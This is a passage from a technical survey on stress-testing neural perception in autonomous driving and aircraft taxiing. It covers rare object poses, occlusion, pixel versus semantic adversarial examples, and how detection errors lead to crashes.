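All of these scenes had cars standing on their wheels. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) turned 3D models in every direction and rendered them against a plain background. The models were of 20 vehicles and 10 other things found near roads, such as traffic lights. They then ran the images through Inception-v3, an image classifier, which gives a single label to a whole image and draws no boxes.

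The researchers first checked that the classifier could recognize objects in rendered images. It correctly named 83% of them in ordinary views, slightly better than its 77% on real photographs. When the researchers then placed each object at random positions, distances and angles, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of poses for the median object. Lighting made little difference. Turning a typical object only about 8° to 10° in the worst direction from a correctly classified pose was enough to change the label.

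The 3.09% reflects distance as well as rotation, because many of the random poses also put the object far away, and the correct answers clustered near the camera. SqueezeDet, by contrast, had trouble with close cars, but its errors there were extra boxes, which a classifier can't produce. The figure also isn't an error rate for traffic, where poses such as an upside-down bus are rare.

Alcorn and colleagues tested YOLOv3, a detector trained on different photographs from Inception-v3, on poses that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabeled. YOLOv3 got 75.5% of them wrong. Its error rate over all poses could be lower, because these poses were chosen because Inception-v3 failed on them, and the test covered only the 13 objects that both training sets included.

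The researchers blame the training photographs, which people take from a narrow range of viewpoints. Training on more poses helped mainly with the objects used in that training. When the researchers trained another classifier, AlexNet, on poses of their 30 objects that had caused failures, its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. Its error rate on seven other objects of the same kinds was still 89.2%.

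These networks are now old, and later ones do better. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) report that EfficientNet, a much larger classifier, failed on 14.5% of random rotations. They tested newer networks on 147 rendered images of 51 kinds of object. For each image, the network had to choose between the right name and one wrong name, so guessing would score 50%.

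Five vision networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones. People with unlimited time scored 98.9% on the rotated objects. The vision-language models, which take both images and text, ranged from 45.8% for Claude 3 Opus to 97.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 62.5%, GPT-4o at 84.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 96.6%.

The test was somewhat unfair to the networks, because EfficientNet had already misclassified nearly half the rotated images, and networks tend to make the same mistakes. But on the other images, the five vision networks averaged only 80%, while people were nearly perfect. Choosing between two names is also easier than a detector's task, which is to find the object and identify it without a hint. Even so, the Gemini results show that a learned system doesn't have to fail on rotated objects.

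Ollikka and colleagues suspect that networks rely too much on details. All the vision networks classified a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, although its overall shape rules that out. Earlier work they cite found that training on rotated photographs helps with objects turned within the plane of the image, but doesn't help much when an object turns in depth, which brings different sides into view.

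Real photographs of those other sides are scarce. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) points out that the best networks were trained on hundreds of millions of images, and that collecting that many images of rare poses is impractical. Rendering them would need a very large library of good 3D models, which did not exist at the time.

Detectors still have trouble with rare viewpoints. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) describes low accuracy on rendered cars seen from high above and attributes it to the shortage of such views in training data. The researchers therefore excluded views steeper than 45°. A camera on a car rarely looks down on another car, but it can get a similar view of the roof when the other car is lying on its side.

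Recent vision-language models also judge orientation poorly, which is a separate skill from naming an object. *RotBench* (2025) includes a set of 50 photographs rotated by various angles. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both identified the rotation every time for only five of them. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) tested whether models detect what is odd in a synthetic image. A Claude Sonnet model scored 94.6 out of 100 when the oddity was a color and 83.4 when it was an orientation. The much smaller Molmo-7B scored 95.3 and 40.8.

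Researchers have had few ways to test detectors on unfamiliar objects using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) found no dataset for this purpose that combined LiDAR with other sensors, so it built one in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Adding an object's laser points to a real scan is less realistic, because the added points differ in brightness from those around them.

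### Hidden objects and current detectors

Today's detectors rarely miss an ordinary object in plain view. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) reports a check in which an off-the-shelf detector found 99.3% of more than 51,000 cars and pedestrians inserted into driving images. The check measured only whether the detector found each object, so it could not reveal extra boxes like those that SqueezeDet drew around close cars.

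Partly hidden objects remain a problem, and a simulator makes it possible to measure how much of each one is hidden. For *Occlusion for Free* (2026), researchers rendered 573 CARLA scenes twice, once as they were and once without whatever stood in the way. A pedestrian's visibility is then

$$v = \frac{\text{pixels showing the pedestrian in the full scene}}{\text{pixels showing the pedestrian with the obstructions removed}}$$

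They counted a pedestrian as occluded if v was below 0.8, which applied to 1,493 of 3,293 pedestrians. With real photographs, a person has to estimate occlusion by eye.

The simulator's labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (2025) describes how CARLA supplies a ground-truth box for every object in the camera's direction, even a car completely hidden behind a building. If testers don't filter these boxes, they will count the hidden car as a miss. The paper's proposed correction keeps any object with at least one visible pixel, but an object that barely shows is still hard to detect. Testers therefore need to set a minimum visibility before they can interpret recall on occluded objects.

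In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested five newer detectors, including YOLOv9 and RT-DETR, on stop signs in CARLA. Fog and low sun had the greatest effect. Hiding part of the sign made the detectors disagree more, and adding bad weather to the obstruction reduced performance. All the effects grew with distance. The researchers confirmed the pattern only qualitatively with data from a real test vehicle.

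They related detection to the distance a car needs to stop. For a speed $s$ in km/h, a reaction time $r$ in seconds and a friction coefficient $f$, that distance in meters is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250f}$$

At 30 mph (48 km/h) with a one-second reaction time, a car needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.75) and 51 m on wet asphalt (0.25). The car must therefore recognize the sign from about twice as far away in bad weather, when the detectors are least able to do so.

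Overlapping vehicles cause errors in other detectors too, although much of the evidence is single examples. In *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the older detector YOLOv5 had trouble separating overlapping cars and pedestrians, and Faster R-CNN labeled a partly hidden car as a truck. In a dense scene from a real highway in *FOMO-3D* (2026), a LiDAR detector classified a vehicle as a cyclist and detected a traffic cone that wasn't there. A detector that combined LiDAR with camera images corrected most such errors but still missed two cones.

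*Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports the overall average precision of PointPillars, a LiDAR detector, on small physical vehicles. This score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.972 when boxes had to reach an intersection over union of 0.5 and 0.802 when they had to reach 0.7, so the detector found most vehicles but placed some boxes imprecisely. When vehicles were close together, it missed some and drew false boxes, as SqueezeDet did when cars overlapped.

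A LiDAR scan can contain almost no points from a hidden vehicle. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) uses the number of unobstructed rays to predict which vehicles a detector will find, on the principle that detection depends mainly on how many laser points land on a vehicle. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) simulates the loss by deleting points from real scans, for example all points in front of the car. This is closer to a blocked sensor than to a truck in the way, because a truck would also reflect laser pulses and add its own points.

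The right fix for a detection error depends on whether the object was visible or hidden. When SqueezeDet drew three boxes around a close car, the image contained everything it needed to draw one, so better training could plausibly help. But training can't recover a car that the laser never reaches. *Clutter Resilient Occlusion Avoidance for Tightly-Coupled Motion-Assisted Detection* (2024) demonstrates in CARLA that the test vehicle can instead plan its path to keep a target car in view. The target was treated as undetectable when fewer than 10 laser points landed on it, as happened when larger vehicles stood in between. With this planner, the detector found the target far more often than with the other planners tested.

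## Changing the scene versus changing the pixels

The searches described so far change something in the scene, such as the time of day, the weather or the position of a car. In much of the research on weaknesses in neural networks, researchers instead make small changes to the pixels of an image until the network's output is wrong. They call the altered image an adversarial example.

### What each search varies

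Let $F$ be the network and $x$ an image. A pixel search looks for the smallest disturbance $\delta$ that changes the output:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert \quad\text{such that}\quad F(x+\delta)\neq F(x)$$

Testers can measure the size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ in several ways. The most common measure, written $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Testers usually fix a limit $\varepsilon$ on this number and ask whether any disturbance within the limit causes an error.

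A semantic search works on a list of scene parameters $s$, which a renderer $R$ turns into an image $x = R(s)$. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, define it in the same form, with a change $\Delta$ to the parameters in place of $\delta$:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert\Delta\rVert \quad\text{such that}\quad F(R(s+\Delta))\neq F(R(s))$$

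Both definitions treat any change in the output as an error. This works for a classifier, because a bus turned by 10° is still a bus, but not for a taxiing network, whose estimates should change when the aircraft moves. *SeFaR* (2026) therefore distinguishes consistency, where the output must stay the same, from a functional requirement, where inputs meeting one condition must produce outputs meeting another. The taxiing tests check a functional requirement, using the aircraft's true position from the simulator.

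The "smallest" change is also hard to define in a semantic search. Jain and colleagues concede that no single distance measure clearly fits such mixed parameters. It is hard to say, for example, how many degrees of heading equal an hour of daylight. The TaxiNet tests did not require such a measure because they searched the full range of every parameter.

The space of scenes is far smaller than the space of images. The TaxiNet scenario has six parameters, so trying ten values of each would take a million scenes. A color image of 360 × 200 pixels, the size used in one version of the taxiing task, contains 216,000 numbers, so trying ten values of each would take $10^{216{,}000}$ images. Nearly all of those images would look like static rather than anything a camera on a runway could record.

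The space of pixel changes, though larger, can be easier to search. If testers have the network's weights, they can compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel, and follow it toward an error. Most simulators provide no gradient for scene parameters. Even where one exists, it may not help much. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that gradient methods work well on pixel noise but could not reliably find the worst rotation or shift of an image.

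Jain and colleagues used a renderer that does supply gradients. Their best search, which mostly rotated the objects, cut the accuracy of VGG-16, an image classifier, from 98.6% to 48.5%. Sampling rotations evenly, up to 43° in either direction, cut it further, to 27.4%, but needed five times as many trials to find an effective counterexample.

### Stress-testing a taxiing network with image disturbances

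A single disturbed image rarely matters to a taxiing aircraft, because the controller can correct the error using the next image. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) looked for sequences of disturbances that would take the aircraft off the taxiway. They used the same airport, type of aircraft and taxiing speed as the reachability studies, and the camera took one image per second.

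Software reduced the 216,000 numbers to 128 before passing them to the network. It cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the image to grayscale and divided it into 128 boxes. It then averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each box, leaving an image of 8 × 16 values between 0 and 1, and shifted the values so that their mean was 0.5, which made the network less sensitive to overall brightness. Julian and colleagues chose such a small input partly to make the network harder to fool.

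The system did well in ordinary conditions. In 400 simulations, under four kinds of cloud and at random times of day between 9 am and 3 pm, the aircraft started up to 5 m from the centerline and pointed up to 20° away from it. After 20 seconds, it was never more than about 1 m from the centerline.

Adaptive stress testing treats the surroundings as a player whose aim is to make the system fail. At each step the player picks a disturbance, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm learns which sequences lead to failure, here a distance of more than 10 m from the centerline. Among failing sequences, the algorithm prefers the most probable one:

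$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(\delta_t)\quad\text{such that the run fails,}\qquad p(\delta_t)=\mathcal N(\delta_t \mid 0,\sigma^2)$$

$\delta_t$ is a single number, the strength of the disturbance at step $t$. Searching over all 128 pixel values at every step would have taken too many simulations, so the researchers reduced the choice to this one number. The learning algorithm chooses only how strongly to disturb each image and whether to push the rudder command left or right. A verification program called Marabou then finds the disturbance of the current image, within that strength, that pushes the command furthest in the chosen direction.

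The aircraft stayed on the taxiway when the maximum strength of the pixel changes was 0.027. At 0.028, which is about 7 levels on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, the search found a 26-step sequence that made it leave the taxiway. At 0.040, a failure took only 11 steps.

The failure at 0.035 was less obvious. Pushing the aircraft left at every step did not force it off the taxiway, but the search found a sequence that first turned the aircraft right, then swung it sharply back across the centerline and off the left side. With a wider choice of strengths, the search found longer sequences in which the aircraft swung from side to side.

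For comparison, the researchers replaced Marabou with random noise. They drew 5,000 random disturbances for each image, which took about as long as Marabou did, and kept the one that changed the rudder command most. When the disturbances had a maximum strength of 0.035, the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centerline.

The sequences are "most probable" only in a loose sense. Nobody measured how often disturbances of each strength occur, and the published scores fit a $\sigma$ of 0.01, so even the weakest failing sequence needs 26 disturbances in a row at 2.8 standard deviations. The formula also treats successive disturbances as independent, although a stain on the runway would appear in consecutive images. And the search did not always find the sequence with the best score. With six strengths, it returned a sequence with a log-likelihood of −249.5, even though the 21-step sequence it had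 found with two strengths scored −147.9 and was still available.

Julian and colleagues' explanation is more useful than the probabilities. They reconstructed full-size images that would produce the disturbed ones, and saw that the disturbances darkened the lines at the taxiway's edges until they were hard to see. They also saw that the aircraft crossed the centerline in a gap between two dashes. To check whether the gap mattered, they replayed the attack from different starting points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed between dashes and otherwise stayed on the taxiway.

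The network is therefore easiest to fool when the centerline is out of view and the edge lines are faint. TaxiNet, a different network, seems to depend on runway markings in a similar way, since it failed at the crossing runway, where both kinds vanish. A pixel search can lead to a cause in the scene, but this one did so only because the researchers examined the images and then varied the aircraft's position, which is a semantic test.

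### The case for each kind of test

Fremont and colleagues argue that semantic failures such as TaxiNet's trouble with shadows "could easily arise in the real world, unlike pixel-level adversarial examples". A semantic counterexample also gives engineers a description they can act on, unlike a pixel counterexample, which is a list of small changes to pixel values. The researchers acted on such a description when they switched off the shadows.

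Pixel failures also tend to weaken when the camera moves. *AdvScene* (2026) took one fixed adversarial patch per scene, computed from a single viewpoint, and rendered it from many others. The patch was effective mostly at favorable angles and distances. In the taxiing study, the aircraft's movement did not weaken the attack because Marabou computed a new disturbance for every image, which is impossible with a fixed mark on the runway.

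The argument for pixel tests is that simulators omit details of real scenes. Julian and colleagues point out that real taxiways have skid marks, puddles and spots of paint, which a scenario covers only if someone thought to include them. Testing every disturbance up to $\varepsilon$ needs no such list, but a small $\varepsilon$ excludes much of what the test was meant to cover and is better suited to sensor noise. A puddle reflecting the sky changes many pixels by far more than 3% of their range. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same objection with a street before and after snowfall, a change that no small limit on pixel values can describe.

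Image disturbances also have a practical advantage, because testers can apply them to a real camera's output. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this on a Volkswagen Passat driving itself at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars. They could add blur or artificial glare to the live images at any time, whereas real glare depends on the sun. Errors on single images poorly predicted which disturbances were dangerous. Artificial raindrops changed the steering network's output considerably, yet the car completed the route even at the highest setting. A high-pass filter, which keeps mainly fine detail, had about an eighth of the average effect on single images, but at the highest setting the car hit an obstacle after 96% of the route.

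The strongest argument for bounded disturbances is that they allow proofs. For a small enough network, software can establish that

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |F(x+\delta)-F(x)|<\eta$$

so that no disturbance within the limit, tried or untried, moves the output by $\eta$ or more. A semantic search can sample a million scenes and still miss the one that fails.

*GUARDIAN* uses this kind of guarantee to build a safety filter for the taxiing task. Without the filter, a disturbance of at most 0.021 drove the aircraft off the runway. The filter uses verification software to calculate the range of positions consistent with the image, allowing for any disturbance up to the limit, which takes about 0.03 seconds. If the planned steering would be unsafe from any position in that range, the filter steers the aircraft to safety instead. The paper proves that, with the filter,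 an aircraft that starts in the safe region stays there.

The proof assumes a known bound on the network's error on undisturbed images. A shadow or a side marking can cause a large error even in an undisturbed image, and if the calibration images contained neither, the assumed bound would be wrong. The guarantee against pixel changes therefore depends on testing the network on enough scenes.

### How realistic semantic failures are

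A renderer can draw a scene that doesn't match its parameters. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw rain only when the rain setting was about 25% or higher, so they set 25% as the minimum for rainy runs. With a lower minimum, the results table would have listed dry runs as light rain, making light rain look harmless.

Parameters can also combine in ways that never occur in reality. A sampler that chose clouds and rain separately would produce heavy rain from a clear sky. The TaxiNet scenario's rule on rain and clouds prevents this, but someone has to think of each rule. Six parameters need only a few rules, while a street scene with a dozen vehicles needs many more. Every missing rule lets the search report failures that could not happen.

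Jain and colleagues asked 30 people to judge their semantic counterexamples. The participants named the object correctly 98% of the time, so the classifier's errors were real errors. But when they compared each changed image with the original, they rated the realism of the change only 6.35 out of 10 on average.

A more recent comparison does favor semantic changes. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, tested MapTR, a network that draws a map of lane lines and road edges from a car's cameras. They altered real driving images in two ways, with pixel noise and with an image generator that could vary such things as shadows and wet surfaces while keeping the road's layout. Two vision-language models then judged whether each image looked realistic:

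| Images | Judged realistic by InternVL3 | Judged realistic by Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| Semantic changes | 79.9% | 84.4% |
| Pixel noise | 52.0% | 28.0% |

Between a sixth and a fifth of the semantic images still looked wrong to the judges, who often disagreed about individual images. The pixel noise was also fairly strong, at up to a tenth of the pixel range, so weaker noise would probably have been less visible.

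Wang and colleagues found the same kinds of failure, including missing and invented road edges, in unaltered images and in their own footage from a real car, for example where shadows were strong. When they ran a route planner on the network's maps, the planned path left the road in 24% to 28% of the images in two groups of the worst real images, compared with 52% of randomly chosen scenes after the semantic search had altered them. The search evidently produced failures of a kind that occurs in reality, but much more severe than those in ordinary driving data.

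Semantic failures are therefore more realistic on average, but a particular one may be unrealistic. Even when the image is flawless and the scene is possible, the failure may not occur with a real camera on a real track.

### Whether the two kinds of robustness go together

A network that resists pixel noise may still fail on new scenes, so developers may not be able to rely on the easier noise test alone. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives a theoretical reason for this doubt. It analyzes an artificial task in which an image contains one strong clue at a known position and many weak clues spread over the rest. A classifier that relies on the strong clue withstands noise, because a small change to each pixel can't erase it, but fails when the image is shifted or rotated and the clue moves. A classifier that adds up the weak clues works wherever they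 are, but small changes to all of them can reverse the total. The paper proves that, for this task, robustness to small noise and robustness to such movements are nearly mutually exclusive.

Real networks need not behave like that example, so we need measurements. The largest set comes from *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which tested 61 object detectors and 76 segmentation networks, which label every pixel with the kind of thing it shows. The paper scored each network by its worst result under pixel attacks and, separately, by its worst result under image corruptions such as fog, blur and snow.

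For the detectors, the two scores showed no correlation. This is weak evidence that the scores are unrelated, because nearly all the detectors failed almost completely on a few corruptions, such as motion blur. Their worst-case scores were therefore all close to zero, which left little variation that could reveal a correlation. For the segmentation networks, attacks that capped the change to any one pixel defeated almost every network, so the results could not be used to tell better networks from worse ones. Attacks that capped the total change instead gave a positive correlation, which the paper calls "not strong" in one place and strong in another.

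The corruptions were also filters applied to photographs, which can imitate fog but can't turn a car around or move the sun. The paper does report that segmentation networks' performance on artificial corruptions closely tracks their performance in real bad weather.

Wang and colleagues compared how well a median filter, which smooths out isolated pixel values, repaired the damage that pixel noise and semantic changes did to MapTR. The pixel noise had removed 72.0% of the road edges that the network normally detected, and the filter restored 80.7% of those. The semantic changes had removed 57.7%, and the filter restored only 35.7% of those. This makes sense, since a shadow is a large smooth region with nothing for such a filter to remove.

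Training against noise produced a similarly uneven result in *RobustVLA* (2025), which trained a robot-control network to tolerate image noise of up to 8/255. The robot's success rate rose from 20.8% to 93.8% with dead pixels in the camera image, but only from 94.3% to 95.6% under changed lighting. Changed lighting had lowered the original network's success rate by less than two points, from 96.0% with no disturbance, so even effective training could have regained little.

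A stronger case for a link comes from *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), which added random noise inside an image classifier. The noise was either independent from unit to unit or correlated across units. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

| Change to the image | No internal noise | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack using gradients (PGD) | 0% | 9% | 35% |
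| Pixel attack without gradients (Square) | 6% | 59% | 75% |
| Rotation | 28% | 30% | 63% |
| Brightness | 57% | 44% | 84% |
| Part of the image hidden | 46% | 44% | 78% |
| Elastic warping | 79% | 79% | 77% |

Correlated noise raised accuracy under both pixel attacks and under most of the other changes, so the two kinds of robustness can improve together. Independent noise raised accuracy under the Square attack by 53 points but barely changed it under rotation and lowered it under brightness changes. A developer who measured only the pixel attacks would have seen improvement in both cases and could not have known which network would work on rotated images. The attack figures may also overstate the noisy networks' robustness, since randomness can disrupt an attacker's search without making the network more robust. This doesn't apply to the other rows, which involve no search.

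Lambertenghi and colleagues report that retraining their steering network on disturbed images also made it drive more reliably on the road, in real rain and glare and with dirt on the windshield. But the disturbances included artificial rain and glare as well as plain noise, so the training had already covered some of the test conditions.

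## When a perception error becomes a crash

Errors on single images were poor predictors of dangerous driving in Lambertenghi and colleagues' road tests. A vehicle responds to a series of images, so the effect of one wrong estimate depends on the estimates that follow it. It also depends on how much room the vehicle has and how the rest of the software reacts.

### A lasting error and a single bad image

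The steering rule from the reachability studies of taxiing is simple enough to work through by hand:

$$u = \tan\bigl(-0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta\bigr)$$

As before, $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ are the network's estimates of the cross-track error (in meters) and heading error (in degrees), and $u$ is the rate of turn. The rule comes from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), where the expression in brackets is the steering angle. The paper's aircraft moves at 5 m/s and has 5 m between its front and back wheels, so the tangent of that angle equals the rate of turn in radians per second.

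Suppose the network always places the aircraft $b$ meters too far to the right, so that $\hat p = p + b$, and gets the heading right. The aircraft settles when it points straight down the runway ($\theta = 0$) and has stopped turning ($u = 0$). That requires

$$-0.74\,(p+b) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=-b$$

A constant error of 3 m therefore moves the aircraft's resting position 3 m to the left. This violates Boeing's 1.5 m requirement but still meets the requirement to stay on the runway, whose edge is 10 m from the centerline. A constant heading error $c$ also shifts the resting position, to $-0.44c/0.74$. This is about 0.6 m for each degree, so an error of 5° also shifts the aircraft by 3 m.

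A 3 m error that lasts for only one image has much less effect. The table below shows this for an aircraft that starts on the centerline, pointing straight, and receives one new image per second. Earlier work on this system assumed that rate, according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024).

| Consecutive images with a 3 m error | Greatest distance from the centerline |
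|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 m |
| 2 | 0.67 m |
| 3 | 0.99 m |
| 4 | 1.29 m |
| 5 | 1.56 m |
| All | 3 m |

After one bad image, the aircraft turns about 2° left, then recovers over the next good images. It takes five bad images in a row to break the 1.5 m rule. At the 33 images per second that Chakraborty and colleagues achieved with their taxiing system, a single bad image would move the aircraft by only about a centimeter.

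Real errors change as the camera moves, and some steer the aircraft into greater danger. If the network mistakes a side marking for the centerline, the calculation has the aircraft settle on that marking. An aircraft near the edge also has a poorer view of the runway, so its errors can grow as it runs out of room.

### Why image error is a poor label for failure

Chakraborty and colleagues needed images labeled safe or unsafe to train a monitor that warns of coming failures. The easiest method is to label an image unsafe whenever the network's estimate is wrong by more than some threshold. When they compared these labels with their computed map of the starting states that lead off the runway, they found that the labels marked some safe states as unsafe and missed some that lead off the runway.

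The aircraft taxied safely from one state with a large estimation error, and the researchers think the steering rule compensated for the error. From another state, the aircraft left the runway even though the error was small enough for the image to count as safe. Raising or lowering the error threshold did not remove the mismatch. The evidence is a map for one set of conditions, with two example runs, so it does not measure how often the labels disagree in general.

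Another method was to train five copies of the network and label an image unsafe if the copies gave different answers. This also failed, because all five sometimes gave the same wrong answer in dangerous states and different answers in safe states near the middle of the map.

The available room also matters for other vehicles. Chakraborty and Bansal tested a wheeled robot that navigated an office using a camera. It planned to go around furniture but turned slightly too little, hitting the corner of a table in one run and the legs of some chairs in another. When they started the robot farther from the chairs, it reached its goal. Moving it back gave it both more room and a clearer view, so we can't tell which prevented the collision.

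### Searching where a missed car could matter

If many errors are harmless, testers can save time by first finding the situations in which an error could change the outcome. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) did this for a simulated car with automatic emergency braking as it approached a stationary car. Radar measures the distance to the stationary car within 30 m. Beyond that range, the system relies on a camera and an image classifier to recognize the car and put the brake system into a warning mode. The specification requires the distance between the cars to stay above zero.

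The search begins without any images. The researchers varied the starting speed from 0 to 40 mph and the starting distance from 0 to 60 m, and simulated the system with two imaginary classifiers, one always right and the other always wrong. Let $U^+$ be the set of starts that are safe with the perfect classifier and $U^-$ the set that are safe with the always-wrong one. The starts worth examining are

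$$U_{\text{uncertain}} = U^+ \setminus U^-$$

which means those that are safe with perfect recognition and unsafe without it. A start outside $U^+$ leads to a crash even with perfect recognition, and a start in $U^-$ is safe even if the classifier never sees the car.

The researchers then tested a real classifier, AlexNet, on pictures matching these starting conditions. They varied the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture, and found that AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. They put such misses back into the full simulation to see whether they caused a crash. The robustness value ρ is the smallest distance to the car, or negative if the simulated vehicle runs past it.

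| Starting speed and distance | Car in the picture | ρ (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | Missed | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Missed | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Moved to the right and recognized | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Missed | −24.38 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Moved to the left and recognized | 12.41 |
| 25 mph, 45 m | Missed | 7.67 |
| 28 mph, 50 m | Missed | 9.93 |

The paired rows are good evidence that the misses caused those crashes, because the speed and distance stayed the same and only the car's sideways position changed. The last two rows show misses that did no harm. Dreossi and colleagues also found that another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 m away, but this made no difference because the radar was already measuring the distance.

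The missed picture probably doesn't fully explain the crashes. A vehicle traveling at 25 mph can stop within the radar's 30 m range by braking moderately, at about 2.1 m/s². The software must therefore have braked late or weakly once the radar could measure the distance.

In a second experiment, the braking system relied on a network to recognize cows and had no radar as a backup. The network was 95% accurate on its validation images, but most of the misclassified images that the researchers tried led to a collision.

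The method assumes that an always-wrong classifier is the worst case, which need not be true. In Julian and colleagues' taxiing attack, pushes to the right and then the left succeeded where constant pushes to the left had failed. An intermittent error could likewise cause a crash from a start that the search has ruled out. Dreossi and colleagues allow a version that avoids the assumption by skipping the always-wrong classifier and searching every start in $U^+$, but this version has more starts to search.

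### Missed pedestrians and phantom obstacles in Apollo

Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving stack, has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, so a perception error passes through several stages before it affects the car's motion. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) introduces SimsV, a fuzzing tool built to trace how such errors affect driving. The tests ran Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator with two cameras and a LiDAR sensor. Apollo also uses radar, but the simulator could not provide radar data.

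SimsV starts from scenes containing one obstacle and repeatedly mutates them by adding, removing, swapping, moving or turning an obstacle, or changing its speed. It keeps a new scene that activates parts of Apollo's networks that the previous one did not or, in another setting, one in which Apollo misses more obstacles. The researchers ran 1,200 scenes for five seconds each, then continued selected ones for up to 45 seconds to see what the errors led to.

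An obstacle's perception rate is the share of frames in which Apollo detected it. With camera and LiDAR combined, the median rate was 0.8 for cars but only 0.3 for pedestrians. Few of these misses had serious results. The paper reports 11 bad outcomes, though its breakdown adds up to 13: eight collisions, four runs that ended in the wrong place and one unnecessary stop. These counts can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the researchers chose which scenes to continue.

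In one collision, Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path that took the person into account. It then lost the pedestrian for a few frames. This gap led to the crash because the planner drew a new path during it, as if the road were clear. Over the four seconds before the crash, Apollo detected the pedestrian in 45% of frames. Detection became steady about half a second before impact, too late to stop.

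According to its documentation, Apollo plans a path around a pedestrian it detects more than 15 m away, but stops temporarily for one who is closer and on its path. In several runs, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian at the longer range, so its path passed too close. If it also missed the pedestrian at short range, it could hit them.

In the four runs that ended in the wrong place, Apollo detected the pedestrian late but still slowed down. It then followed the walking pedestrian while trying to return to its planned path, and ended up in the wrong lane or, in one run, hit the sidewalk. Pham and colleagues say Apollo should have waited for the pedestrian to pass. The perception module was detecting the pedestrian correctly by then, so better detection at that point would not have helped.

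The unnecessary stop happened because Apollo detected an obstacle directly ahead when nothing was there. Such a stop is usually less dangerous than missing a pedestrian, but a car following closely could hit the vehicle from behind.

In another collision, Apollo never detected a deer crossing the road. Replacing the deer with a pedestrian of ordinary height prevented the crash, which supports the researchers' diagnosis. For the other failures, they inferred the causes by examining the runs. Their explanation of the lost pedestrian fits the sequence of events, but rerunning the scenario with the missing detections restored would test it more directly.

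### Duration, timing and distance

Driving software usually has a tracker, which keeps a record of an object for a while after the detector loses it. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If a detector repeatedly misses the car in eight images and detects it in the ninth, the tracker never drops the car, even though the miss rate is 89%. A detector that misses the car in 14 images out of 100 causes a crash if those misses are consecutive. Recall averages over all images, so it is higher for the second detector even though that detector causes the crash.

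A gap in detection can also cause harm after it ends. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports highway simulations in which the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. Collisions followed in 27.3% of runs. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were less common, but the distance between vehicles fell below 1 m in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without the error.

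The effect of distance is easiest to see in the braking that a late detection demands. For an object moving at constant speed, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use a formula equivalent to

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R-\Delta v\,t_r)}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed at which the car is closing on the object, $R$ is the distance between them and $t_r$ is the reaction time. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car approaching a stationary object at 10 m/s needs to brake at 1.1 m/s² if it detects the object 50 m away, 2.9 m/s² at 20 m and 7.1 m/s² at 10 m. Below 8 m it needs more than 10 m/s², which the researchers take as the limit of emergency braking. Doubling the speed to 20 m/s raises the requirement at 50 m from 1.1 to 4.5 m/s².

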